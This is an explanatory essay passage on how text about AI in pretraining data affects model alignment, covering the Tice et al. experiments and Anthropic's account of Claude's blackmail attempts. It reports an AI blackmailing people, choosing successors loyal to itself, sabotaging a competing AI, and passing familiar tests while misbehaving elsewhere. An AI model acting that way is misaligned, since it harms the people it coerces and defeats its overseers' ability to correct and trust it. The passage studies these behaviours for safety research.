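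In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the text about AI. One version had the ordinary mix. For another, they replaced about 9% of the text to remove most discussion of AI and passages about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. Other versions had the ordinary mix plus artificial documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the text when spread throughout training.

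The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the model has to choose whether to design a successor loyal to the developers or one loyal to the model. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 were new to every version.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, familiar scenarios | New scenarios | Familiar scenarios, after post-training |
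|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence of what it was inclined to do. The 9% and 74% are too far from 50% to be the result of guessing, and they are good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers such questions.

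The third row fits the theory less well. Spreading bad examples throughout training made no difference in new scenarios, and after post-training the resulting model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen a great deal of it. If so, including stories like HAL's in the training data might be beneficial, as long as later training teaches the model to behave differently.

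The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and safety research as well as novels, and the artificial documents included lectures and textbook chapters. Using only stories about good AI, including public-domain novels rewritten to add one (such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion), produced much weaker results. Most of a story is about scenery and other characters, and the adventures had little in common with the test scenarios. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and they only had to choose between two printed options, which is much easier than running a company's email for a day.

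### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

Anthropic's researchers have traced Claude's blackmail attempts to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more careful technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar position the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

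Two of their results support this. In a related test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour may be partly tied to the Claude character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI also helped, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

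Neither result shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories could help even if bad ones had done no harm, and nobody has retrained Claude without science fiction to check. Training without any stories worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Training on examples in which the model only declined to do so reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while training on examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. There is therefore stronger evidence that a lack of good guidance caused the blackmail than that science fiction did.

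A person blackmailed by a model is no better off if the model is only acting out a story, and an agent that plays a villain while it has access to real servers can do real damage. But the cause of the behavior affects how to fix it, because a habit picked up from text should be easier to change with more text than a settled goal that the model tries to protect.

People can also use fiction to deliberately train bad behaviour into a model. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that most of the training data that passed safety screening but still made a model misaligned was fiction and role-play.

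### Remove the bad stories or add better ones?

Removing stories from the training text is probably the worse remedy. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped much less than adding good examples to the unfiltered text. A model that has never read about an AI facing temptation may not recognise the situation when it arises. It would also be less useful to anyone who wanted help with a safety problem or an essay on Čapek. The case is stronger for removing specific material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching.

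Adding text takes fairly little compute, because it works even near the end of pretraining. Models trained with the added good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general ability tests. Many of the documents that worked best described a system that considered the harmful action, saw its appeal and decided against it, rather than presenting AI as always harmless. Stories written for this purpose may therefore need as much conflict as the older stories.

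Training a model on scenarios similar to a test may teach it only to pass that test. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues think their broader methods avoid this problem better, but they don't claim that stories could stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

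Novelists have little reason to feel guilty about how AI models behave. A long novel is about 130,000 tokens, so the bad examples that Tice and colleagues spread through pretraining were equivalent to roughly 38,000 novels, and a single novel would be about one part in four million of all the pretraining text. A famous plot has more influence because thousands of people summarise and discuss it, but developers still decide which texts a model is trained on and how often. They can add better examples without asking anyone to stop writing or reading about machines that go wrong.

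Both groups tested one model at a time, so it is still unknown whether stories of machine wars make AI agents quicker to suspect one another. Such stories may have contributed to the suspicion in Anthropic's shared-server experiment, though the disappearance of the agents' programs is a simpler explanation. Repeating the experiment with models that differ only in what they have read about AI, like those of Tice and colleagues, would help to separate the two explanations, but such models are not yet capable enough to run a server.
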